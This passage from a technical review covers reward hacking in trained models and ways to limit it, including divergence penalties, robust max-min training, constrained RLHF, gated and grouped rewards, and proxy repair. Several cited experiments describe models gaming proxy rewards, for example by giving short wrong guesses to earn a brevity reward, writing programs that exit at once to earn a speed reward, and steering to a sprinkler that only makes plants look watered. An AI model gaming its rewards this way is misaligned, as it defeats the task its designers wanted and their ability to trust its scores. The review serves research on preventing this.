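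| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty produced a much worse policy than the base policy in every case, while training with the χ² penalty always improved on the base policy. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between seeds. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained for long enough could hack that model too. They also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which designers can't do in practice.

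### Guarding against every correlated goal

The theorem gives a safe lower limit, but the limit is sometimes lower than necessary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case instead. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one that would make the current policy look worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. With rewards scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the worst case is

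r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²)

where a is the policy's gain in proxy reward. Subtracting a² removes the part of the policy's movement that raises the proxy. The possible true rewards can disagree only about the rest.

Suppose training shifts a normally distributed proxy up by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, which makes χ² about 1.72. With r at 0.9, this formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.53, compared with 0.48 from the earlier theorem. With r at 0.5, the lower bounds are −0.23 and −0.27, so neither rules out a loss.

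A second version of the method, Linear Max-Min, is closer to learning metric weights. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights, and considers only weights that give the right correlation. This excludes many strange rewards that the first version, Max-Min, has to guard against.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with ORPO, the training algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues built around their penalty. In the table, zero is the base policy's average. The worst cases exclude situations the base policy never reaches, where the possible true reward has no lower limit.

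| Environment | Method | True reward | Worst case, any correlated reward | Worst case, weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
| Traffic | Max-Min | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Linear Max-Min | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 |
| Pandemic | Max-Min | 1.25 | −63 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic | Linear Max-Min | 3.65 | −682,000 | 0.65 |
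| Chatbot | ORPO | 8.30 | −1.84 | not tested |
| Chatbot | Max-Min | 5.38 | −0.10 | not tested |

The enormous losses come from rewards that probably nobody would want, so the last column is more informative for composite rewards. In that column, only Linear Max-Min had a worst case better than the base policy. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. Max-Min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance across a wide range of these correlations, so its advantage extended beyond the worst case.

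Some of the improvement came from measuring departure more accurately. ORPO estimates χ² with a second neural network, and training that network longer made the policy reach situations unknown to the base policy less often. In the tomato task, ORPO with this change had a slightly better worst case than Max-Min (−1.09 against −1.37), although it reached unknown situations more often.

Choosing the correlation r is also difficult. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained with r at 0.3 had a worst case of −22 when tested at 0.9, while the policy trained at 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330. In theory, a policy trained for a given correlation should have the best worst case at that correlation. Training evidently didn't find the best policy, so these results don't show how well the method would work if it did.

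### Rare, extreme scores

Training from human feedback usually penalises KL divergence, not χ². *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy can keep nearly all its behaviour the same but raise the probability of answers with errors above t to 10/t. The average proxy reward then rises by about 15 whatever the value of t, because the average size of these errors grows in proportion to t while their probability falls in proportion to 1/t.

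| Errors above | How often the policy writes such answers | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

Replacing 10 with a bigger number can make the gain in proxy reward arbitrarily large, and a large enough t will still keep the KL divergence close to zero. If the true goal has light tails, a policy with so little KL divergence can't do much to advance it, so people get almost nothing however high the proxy reward rises.

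Measuring how often the policy reaches each situation doesn't solve the problem if the penalty is still KL. A χ² penalty does solve it here, because χ² grows from about 100,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last. In general, the average error can't rise by more than the error's standard deviation times √χ². If the error's tails are so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite, this bound gives no protection either.

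Heavy tails can also cause proxy dominance in a weighted sum. When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is very large, one term usually accounts for most of it. Suppose three equally weighted proxies have independent errors of the kind in the table. One error above 20 is about 125 times as likely as two errors above 10. A search for the highest totals would mostly find answers that one proxy scores far too high, even though the weights are equal.

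Light-tailed errors are safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, if a proxy is exact for very good and very bad summaries but noisy for average ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to average summaries that the proxy overrates.

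Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, and so were one model's scores for random text. The other model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The models' scores therefore seem to have light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

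The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Proxies with a fixed range, such as scores from 0 to 1, can't produce the unlimited gains in the table. But limiting an unbounded score causes problems if extreme values matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### The cost of caution

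In the first example, caution gives up 1.8 of a possible 2.6 if the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were right. Assuming too low a correlation causes a similar loss. Suppose training can only shift the average of a normally distributed proxy. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a best shift of 1.0 standard deviation when the correlation is 0.9, but only 0.39 when it is 0.5. Designers who assume 0.5 when the real correlation is 0.9 would give up about 60% of the available improvement.

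The true reward lost to caution varied widely in the experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and 86% in insulin treatment, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. Max-Min's true reward was 25% lower than ORPO's in traffic and 35% lower for the chatbot, but higher in the pandemic simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that their lower limit sometimes can't rise above zero even when some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward. In those cases, a designer who insisted on the guarantee would keep the base policy.

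Caution about the weights doesn't protect qualities that none of the proxies measures, such as politeness, because losing them doesn't change the worst case over the weights. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this by including features that the proxy had left out, such as commuting time and the political cost of lockdowns. Linear Max-Min's worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic. Max-Min's stayed at −0.06 and −1.11, so Max-Min now did better than Linear Max-Min in traffic but still did worse in the pandemic.

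A penalty on departure from the base policy can help here, because it doesn't depend on which qualities the proxies measure. If the base policy insults the reader in one summary in 10,000 and the trained policy does so in one in 100, the change adds about 0.98 to the χ² divergence but only 0.04 to the KL divergence. But the penalty also discourages useful behaviour that was rare before, such as warning readers about an error in the original document. And if the base policy is already rude, the penalty does nothing to make it more polite.

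## Do limits on each proxy work better than weights?

A penalty for diverging from the base policy discourages all changes, including wanted ones. Designers can instead limit how much each proxy contributes to the reward.

A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between proxies. With weights of 0.2 for consistency, 0.7 for coverage and 0.1 for brevity, 0.1 more coverage makes up for 0.35 less consistency, even if the summary is already full of mistakes. Different weights change the rate, but a gain on one proxy can still offset a loss on another. Normalising each reward before adding them, as in *GDPO* (2026), doesn't prevent this either.

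Limits restrict how far a gain on one proxy can make up for a loss on another. The table applies five rules to the two summaries from the running example. Summary A scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.5 for coverage and 0.8 for brevity, while B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The thresholds t are 0.8 for consistency and 0.5 for both coverage and brevity.

| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w1 r1 + w2 r2 + w3 r3 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
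| Ceilings | sum of wk × min(rk, tk) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gate on consistency | weighted sum if r1 ≥ t1, otherwise 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Joint requirement | 1 if every rk ≥ tk, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest score | min(r1, r2, r3) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only the weighted sum favours B. With ceilings, B's coverage above 0.5 earns nothing, so it can't pay for the mistakes.

The lowest-score rule needs no thresholds, but it only works if the proxies share a scale. METEOR's scores in REMOR were so small that they would nearly always have been the lowest, and the other proxies would rarely have affected the reward.

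### Where two rewards stop helping

Designers need to know where a proxy stops helping to set a ceiling on it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for these points in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they believe was the first study of overoptimisation in combined reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which compares the model's line with the line a person wrote. The other was intent, which is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

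The true goal was an average of six other metrics, and nobody rated the results. Three of the metrics measured how well the outputs matched the human wording, and three measured the outputs' variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose them to show Goodhart's law with both rewards, not to model human preferences. So the study tests what to do about turning points, but it can't show how common they are.

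Training on either METEOR or intent alone first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The reward values at which the score began to fall can't be used directly as limits, because the two rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs, as a function of METEOR and intent, and found its highest point, which differed from the separate turning points. For the constrained training, they set thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

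A simple formula shows why the turning points move. Suppose a summary's value to readers is 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy, where x is coverage and y is supporting detail. The xy term is subtracted because both use up the reader's patience. If y stays at 0, the value peaks at x = 1. If training on coverage also raises detail half as fast, the value peaks at x = 0.86. The best combination is 0.67 of each, which gives a value of 1.33. Setting both to 1, the turning point for each when the other is 0, gives a value of only 1.0.

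### Multipliers as learned weights

Moskovitz and colleagues turned the thresholds into constraints on training:

maximise v0, subject to vi ≥ θi for every reward i

Here vi is the policy's average score on reward i, θi is the threshold, and v0 is the main objective. In the two best versions, the main objective was to keep the policy close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

The standard method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier μi of zero or more. The policy maximises the following expression while the multipliers minimise it:

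v0 + μ1(v1 − θ1) + ... + μK(vK − θK)

For fixed multipliers, the thresholds only subtract a constant, so the policy trains on a weighted sum whose weights are the multipliers. The multipliers then change by

μi ← μi + η(θi − vi)

where η is the step size. A reward below its threshold gains weight, and one above it loses weight. Under the linear credits that cause weight collapse, by contrast, a leading proxy goes on gaining weight for as long as it leads. But if the policy can't reach a threshold, that multiplier keeps growing, which is also the weakness of *JudgePanel*'s targets.

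These updates can be unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues converted each multiplier into a bounded weight. For minimum thresholds, they used the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−μi)), which lies between 0 and 1. To make a reward match its threshold exactly, they used tanh(μi), which lies between −1 and 1, so a negative weight can push an excessive score back down. With two rewards, the main objective's weight is 2 minus the sum of the other weights.

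Suppose both multipliers start at 0, METEOR averages 0.18, intent averages 0.50 and η is 10. METEOR is 0.05 short of its threshold, so its multiplier rises to 0.5. Intent is 0.02 over, so its multiplier falls to −0.2. (The published algorithm also scales each step by the slope of the bounding function, which this example leaves out.)

| Objective | Sigmoid weight, before → after | Tanh weight, before → after |
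|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.46 |
| Intent | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0 → −0.20 |
| Closeness to the original model | 1.00 → 0.93 | 2.00 → 1.74 |

### Which constraints helped

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five versions of PPO training, with five random seeds each.

| Version | What it does | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a fixed weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | Below the best two |
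| PPO-SAT | Penalises squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | Below the best two |
| All-PPO | Maximises a weighted sum, with the thresholds as ceilings | Below the best two |
| μ-PPO | Stays close to the original model, with the thresholds as minimums | Second |
| ξ-PPO | Stays close to the original model and hits the thresholds exactly | Slightly higher than μ-PPO at the end |

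The comparison was reasonably fair to fixed weights, because PPO and PPO-SAT used the best settings from ten trial runs, and finding the thresholds also took ten runs. ξ-PPO's score held up better than PPO's when training ran three times as long. With μ-PPO, intent kept rising past its threshold, which may explain μ-PPO's slightly lower final score.

All-PPO's result suggests that ceilings alone don't explain the improvement. All-PPO kept both rewards below their thresholds, but its multipliers and scores could swing widely during training. The theory guarantees that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge, but not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to provide that guarantee for language models trained with minimum thresholds.

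The results depended on the exact thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The thresholds from the fitted surface also worked better than the separate turning points.

Moskovitz and colleagues avoided the ten preliminary runs by using the Nelder-Mead method to search for thresholds during a single run. For two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs, trains the policy towards each and measures the evaluation score. It then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two to get a possible replacement. Suppose the worst pair is 0.44 for intent and 0.18 for METEOR, and the others are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.18). Their midpoint is (0.47, 0.19), so the next candidate is (0.50, 0.20). The method goes further in that direction if the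 new pair is the best so far, and makes a shorter move if it scores poorly.

This search reached a strong score in 256,000 training steps, while ten preliminary runs take 1.28 million. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that few threshold pairs were achievable, so the starting candidates may already have included a good one.

### Constraints and gates in larger models

Later work uses constraints to make language models safer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known version, Safe RLHF. This method learns a helpfulness reward and a harm cost from separate human preferences, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

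In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the policy broke the limit and fell once the policy complied. A looser limit made answers more helpful and less harmless. The paper chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance, but that number is on the scale of a learned cost model, so a limit like this is no easier to interpret than a weight.

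Limits on averages also still let high scores on some answers compensate for low scores on others. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that its constraint applies in expectation, not to each answer. A summarising assistant could meet an average consistency threshold of 0.8 by scoring 0.9 on five documents and 0.3 on a sixth.

Constraints don't always prevent reward hacking either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on maths and programming. They report that correctness fell substantially whether the rewards were additive, normalised or constrained. For example, models gave short guesses to earn a brevity reward, or wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a speed reward.

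The theorem covers rules for combining two pass-or-fail rewards that treat both rewards alike and give more for one success than for none. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. A careful solution is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, and is always correct when it is short. The rewards for being correct and being short add up to an average of 1.1 for the guess and 1.01 for the careful solution. The theorem shows that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the policy ends up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly careful.

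Li, Woo and colleagues' remedy is a gate that gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. One such reward is P × (1 + 0.5A), where P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a short one. With this reward, the guess averages 0.15 and the careful solution 0.96. The lowest-score rule would give both 0.1 on average, because each is correct and short 10% of the time. That rule would therefore stop rewarding wrong guesses but wouldn't encourage careful solutions.

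Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when trained with the gated reward, compared with 22.0% when trained with the sum. The model trained with the gated reward also gave answers 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. In Verma's training logs, none of four runs that normalised rewards separately beat a version with a gate on correctness. This also supports gating, but only weakly, because two of the four runs had technical failures.

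A gate requires designers to know which reward should come first. Li, Woo and colleagues choose that reward automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. Their method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but it doesn't measure what people want. A proxy that gave every answer the same score would not change the policy at all, so the method would pick it.

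### Criteria that must hold together

Checklist rewards, which combine dozens of proxies, have the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured it before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so an answer could omit that recommendation and still score higher by naming relevant items.

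The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

R = sum over groups of (group's weight × product of its criteria's scores) / total weight

Each criterion scores 0 or 1. Suppose three of ten equally weighted criteria form a group, and the policy satisfies the hard one, correct triage, 30% of the time and each of the two easy ones 90% of the time. In a weighted sum, making any of them ten percentage points more likely raises the expected reward by 0.01. If the group instead earns its combined weight only when all three are satisfied, and the criteria are independent, the same improvement adds 0.024 for triage and 0.008 for an easy criterion, so training favours the criterion that usually fails.

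ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which withholds the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds for the trained models. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were never used in training.

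| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, better weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

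Tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing duplicates and penalising needless tests did not improve appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. This is the most direct evidence that limits can help when better weights don't.

However, the joint requirement may not be what helped, because partial credit within groups worked about as well, and so did asking the judge model for one overall score. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

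Every trained model in the table gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Under ProRubric it was still 50.3 at that point but ended at 35.3. Grouping slowed and reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

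The benefit varies by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In writing, even the weighted sum improved appropriateness, by 16 points. The judge in these tests was a language model. On a separate set of physician labels, its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

### Flattening rewards above a target

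A hard ceiling gives no credit for going further. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a gradual one:

u = sum over k of log σ(rk − refk)

Here σ is the sigmoid, rk is a reward learned from pairwise preferences, and refk is the reward of a response that is good enough. Raising a reward from 3 below its reference to 2 below adds 0.92 to u, but raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08.

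The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which σ(rk − refk) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on property k. If these judgements are independent, adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log probability that the response beats the reference on every property. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and on harmlessness, while a second has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have equal totals, but the transformed rewards favour the first response, which has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with 45% for the second.

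Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. They used a larger reward model, which wasn't used in training, to check whether answers beat the starting model's median on both properties. At a given distance from the starting model, training on the transformed sum produced answers that passed this test more often.

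The transformation's advantage was largest after a lot of training, when optimizing the raw rewards led to reward hacking. In separate tests with one reward, it also made the model less likely to write lists or tell people to consult a professional. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may share some of their errors.

### Setting the limits

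Thresholds usually need human judgements too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says that a rule for stopping needs separate, protected evidence of quality, and the same applies to choosing a threshold. In a run with 154 ratings, a search that tried eight sets of thresholds would have about 19 ratings for each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.32. The search could avoid terrible thresholds but couldn't reliably choose between good ones.

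Strict joint requirements can also leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. If it meets each of three independent requirements 20% of the time, it meets all three in only 0.8% of answers. About 94% of groups of eight answers would then contain no passing answer, so the algorithm would get no signal from them. ProRubric's single-group version had a similar problem, because all the answers in about two thirds of its sampled groups received the same reward. Partial credit is a sensible way to reduce this problem, since it did little harm in the medical experiment.

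A ceiling set too low stops useful progress. With a coverage ceiling of 0.5, the summarising assistant gets no extra reward for going above that level, even on a short document whose readers would welcome more coverage. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that using the same reference for every prompt made results worse than leaving the rewards unchanged. A reference that is too low ends learning early, while one that is too high has almost no effect, so the combined reward stays close to an ordinary sum.

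One study sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model to estimate what a good response to that prompt would score. It set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile when training on helpfulness and a second reward, and at the 85th when training on helpfulness alone. This requires no new human ratings, but it defines "good enough" by what the starting model can already do. If three quarters of the model's summaries contain invented figures, even the 75th percentile may be too low a standard for factual consistency.

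## How should scarce human judgements be used?

Weights, thresholds and penalties all depend on human judgements. When judgements are scarce, designers should save them for questions that can't be answered from training data. For example, designers can detect proxy collapse without asking anyone, but they need people to judge whether it does any harm.

### Checks that need no people

The effective number of proxies falls when the weights collapse. To detect proxy dominance, designers can calculate how much of the variation in the composite reward comes from each proxy. The earlier formula for these shares assumed that the proxies vary independently. A version that also works for correlated proxies is

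share of proxy k = wk × cov(rk, R) / var(R)

where the covariance and variance are among answers to the same prompt. The shares add up to one, although a proxy that tends to fall when the total rises has a negative share. Designers should also track the spread of each proxy's scores, because comparisons give little information about a proxy that hardly varies.

Suppose the summarising assistant starts with equal weights and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1 on every proxy. Later, consistency has a weight of 0.40 and a spread of 0.03, coverage has a weight of 0.35 and a spread of 0.20, and brevity has a weight of 0.25 and a spread of 0.02. The table assumes independent proxies.

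| Measure | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of proxies | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Coverage's share of the variance | 33% | 97% |
| Spread of brevity scores | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Coverage determines almost every update, even though the weights look reasonable. A typical comparison also provides only about 1/25 as much information about brevity's weight as it did before.

A low spread in brevity scores is harmless if their average is near the maximum, because the policy has then learned to be brief. It is more worrying if the average is low, since all the summaries are then too long.

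### A check with fresh judgements

Designers can check whether summaries have got worse by showing readers two summaries of the same document in random order, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. If readers like both versions equally, they pick the current policy's summary 50% of the time. The weight learner must not have already used these judgements.

The number of comparisons needed to detect a fall in the win rate from 50% to p is

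n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (0.5 − p)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a fall of that size) at 80%.

| Win rate after the fall | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | about 780 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 30% | 47 |

The assistant's 154 judgements per run are too few to detect a fall to 40% with this power, even if designers use them all to run the check rather than to learn the weights.

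Repeated checks require more comparisons. Five independent checks at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a fall to 40% then takes 290 comparisons per check.

Designers can use the same judgement first in a check and then to learn the weights, as long as they collect new judgements for the next check.

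### How often to update the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems describe how a fixed, incomplete proxy goes wrong, also analyse a proxy that a person can change after each interval of length δ. Each time, the person sees everything that has happened so far and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off.

A good proxy includes the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of cost). Proposition 4 guarantees that utility rises over an interval under these main conditions:

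- The system is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources.
- The chosen attributes are strictly more sensitive than the omitted ones.
- The state changes at a speed below ε.
- Every state within a distance of εδ lies in the region around the current state where efficient gains in the proxy also raise utility.

The proof also assumes diminishing returns to each attribute and smooth utility and cost functions.

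The last two conditions limit the time between human checks to at most the radius of the safe region divided by the system's speed, so a system that moves twice as fast needs checking twice as often. The safe region also shrinks as the sensitivities become more equal, so later checks have to be closer together.

Suppose the recommender from the earlier example follows the path in its table at 0.5 units of distance per day. Utility peaks after about 13 days, and the proxy peaks after about 29. A designer who checks weekly finds utility at 19.1 after one week and just under its peak of 20 after two, and can then switch the system off. A designer who first checks after 30 days finds utility at 14.1, below where it started.

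The guarantee still ends when an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the least sensitive one in the proxy, which can happen before the system reaches the best possible state. But if the system can also hold all omitted attributes fixed, Proposition 5 gives a way to reach it. At each interval, the person makes a proxy from only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system gradually trades one for the other.

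These results assume that the person can observe the state exactly, knows which attributes matter most at that moment and can always change the proxy. A weight learner instead has to estimate the sensitivities from noisy judgements. If the assistant's designers updated five times in a run, they would have about 31 judgements for each update. The theory suggests timing updates by how far the policy has moved, but it doesn't give the number of judgements each update needs.

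### Training until the proxy stops helping

Ye and Benton (2026) tested a practical version of this cycle in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a policy on a proxy, a language model that grades outputs, until overoptimisation began. They then collected expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, updated the proxy and continued training. In their experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert.

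The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that gain the other methods recovered and how many times fewer expert samples they used.

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
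|---|---|---|
| Grader without feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with a rubric based on feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the rubric version, the expert scored 100 new outputs after every 50 training steps. Training continued unless the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation. The scored outputs then joined the pool for the next update, so each served as both a check and training data. Ye and Benton checked every 50 steps because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse. Updating the rubric after the first round brought little further improvement.

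Evaluating the rubrics took far more human feedback than writing them. Writing a rubric took 10 graded outputs, while choosing the best rubrics took 800 for stories and 960 for plans. The researchers needed about a thousand samples to get a clean measure of the correlation between proxy and expert. Even a positive correlation didn't guarantee that training on the proxy would help.

Written comments made a large difference. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. Training on the comments alone worked as well as training on both. For the summarising assistant, a reader's note that a figure isn't in the document may therefore be more useful than another rating.

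The method still needs a lot of data by the assistant's standards. Even the smallest fine-tuned version for stories started with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 at each update. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Penalties written by a model

A method from October 2026 uses people only before training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start with a reward model trained on human preferences and let language models look for its faults while the policy trains. Their reward is

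R = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

| Step | Ye and Benton | Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Language model as grader | Reward model trained on human preferences |
| Finding faults during training | Expert, played by a language model | Language model reads 32 responses every five steps |
| Changing the reward | New rubric or fine-tuning | The same model writes a penalty |
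| Scoring every response | Updated grader | Reward model, plus a judge model that applies penalties |

They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories, and estimated true quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
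| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training with penalties did better than the best checkpoint from training without them, so even perfect early stopping would not have matched it. The reward model's scores were lower with penalties, as expected if the policy was exploiting fewer of the model's faults.

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues point out that a harmless habit can become a problem when it appears in most responses. People comparing two responses at a time could easily miss such a habit. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours didn't prevent reward hacking, though adding penalties still helped.

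The main weakness is that a language model decides what counts as a fault. It may overlook a fault that human readers would notice, or penalise something they like. In the counselling run, it wrote 20 penalties after reading about 1,280 of the run's 102,400 responses. People could review 20 short descriptions for approval with little effort, but the experiment didn't include that step.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

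Designers can also use judgements to correct an existing reward where it is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = proxy + g

In each round, they train a policy on the repaired reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. They then fit g by minimising three terms:

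1. the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences
2. a penalty on corrections to either behaviour in pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly
3. a penalty on corrections to the preferred behaviour in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

The third term reflects the idea that faulty rewards usually score bad behaviour too highly. If the composite reward favours summary B and a reader prefers A, the method lowers B's reward instead of raising A's. Both penalties weaken as data accumulates, in case the idea is wrong for a particular proxy. Unlike new weights, g can also depend on qualities that none of the proxies measures, such as rudeness.

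The tests used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering simulations from earlier studies of reward hacking. A program generated noisy preferences from the true reward. Each update used 361 preferences in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The program compared every run of one policy with every run of the other, so 19 runs of each policy produced 361 preferences.

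After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best alternative in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives in every task. These included learning a reward from scratch and limiting divergence from the reference policy. Each result is an average of three runs.

The choice of comparisons contributed to this. In the tomato task, the proxy rewards a robot for visiting a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered. An alternative method compared runs of the current policy with one another, but nearly all of them headed for the sprinkler, so the preferences showed only which tomatoes along that route were worth visiting. The reference policy's purpose is to show different behaviour, so it didn't have to be good, and a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

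Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data. It also makes the strong assumption that people's preferences are noiseless and based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour.

For the summarising assistant, having people compare current summaries with the original model's would measure the win rate and provide data for a repair. But collecting hundreds of preferences per update would exceed its budget.

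### Looking for conflicts

Another way to find mistakes in the proxy is to look for outputs that it scores highly but the base policy rarely writes, or the reverse. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, measure this conflict for each response:

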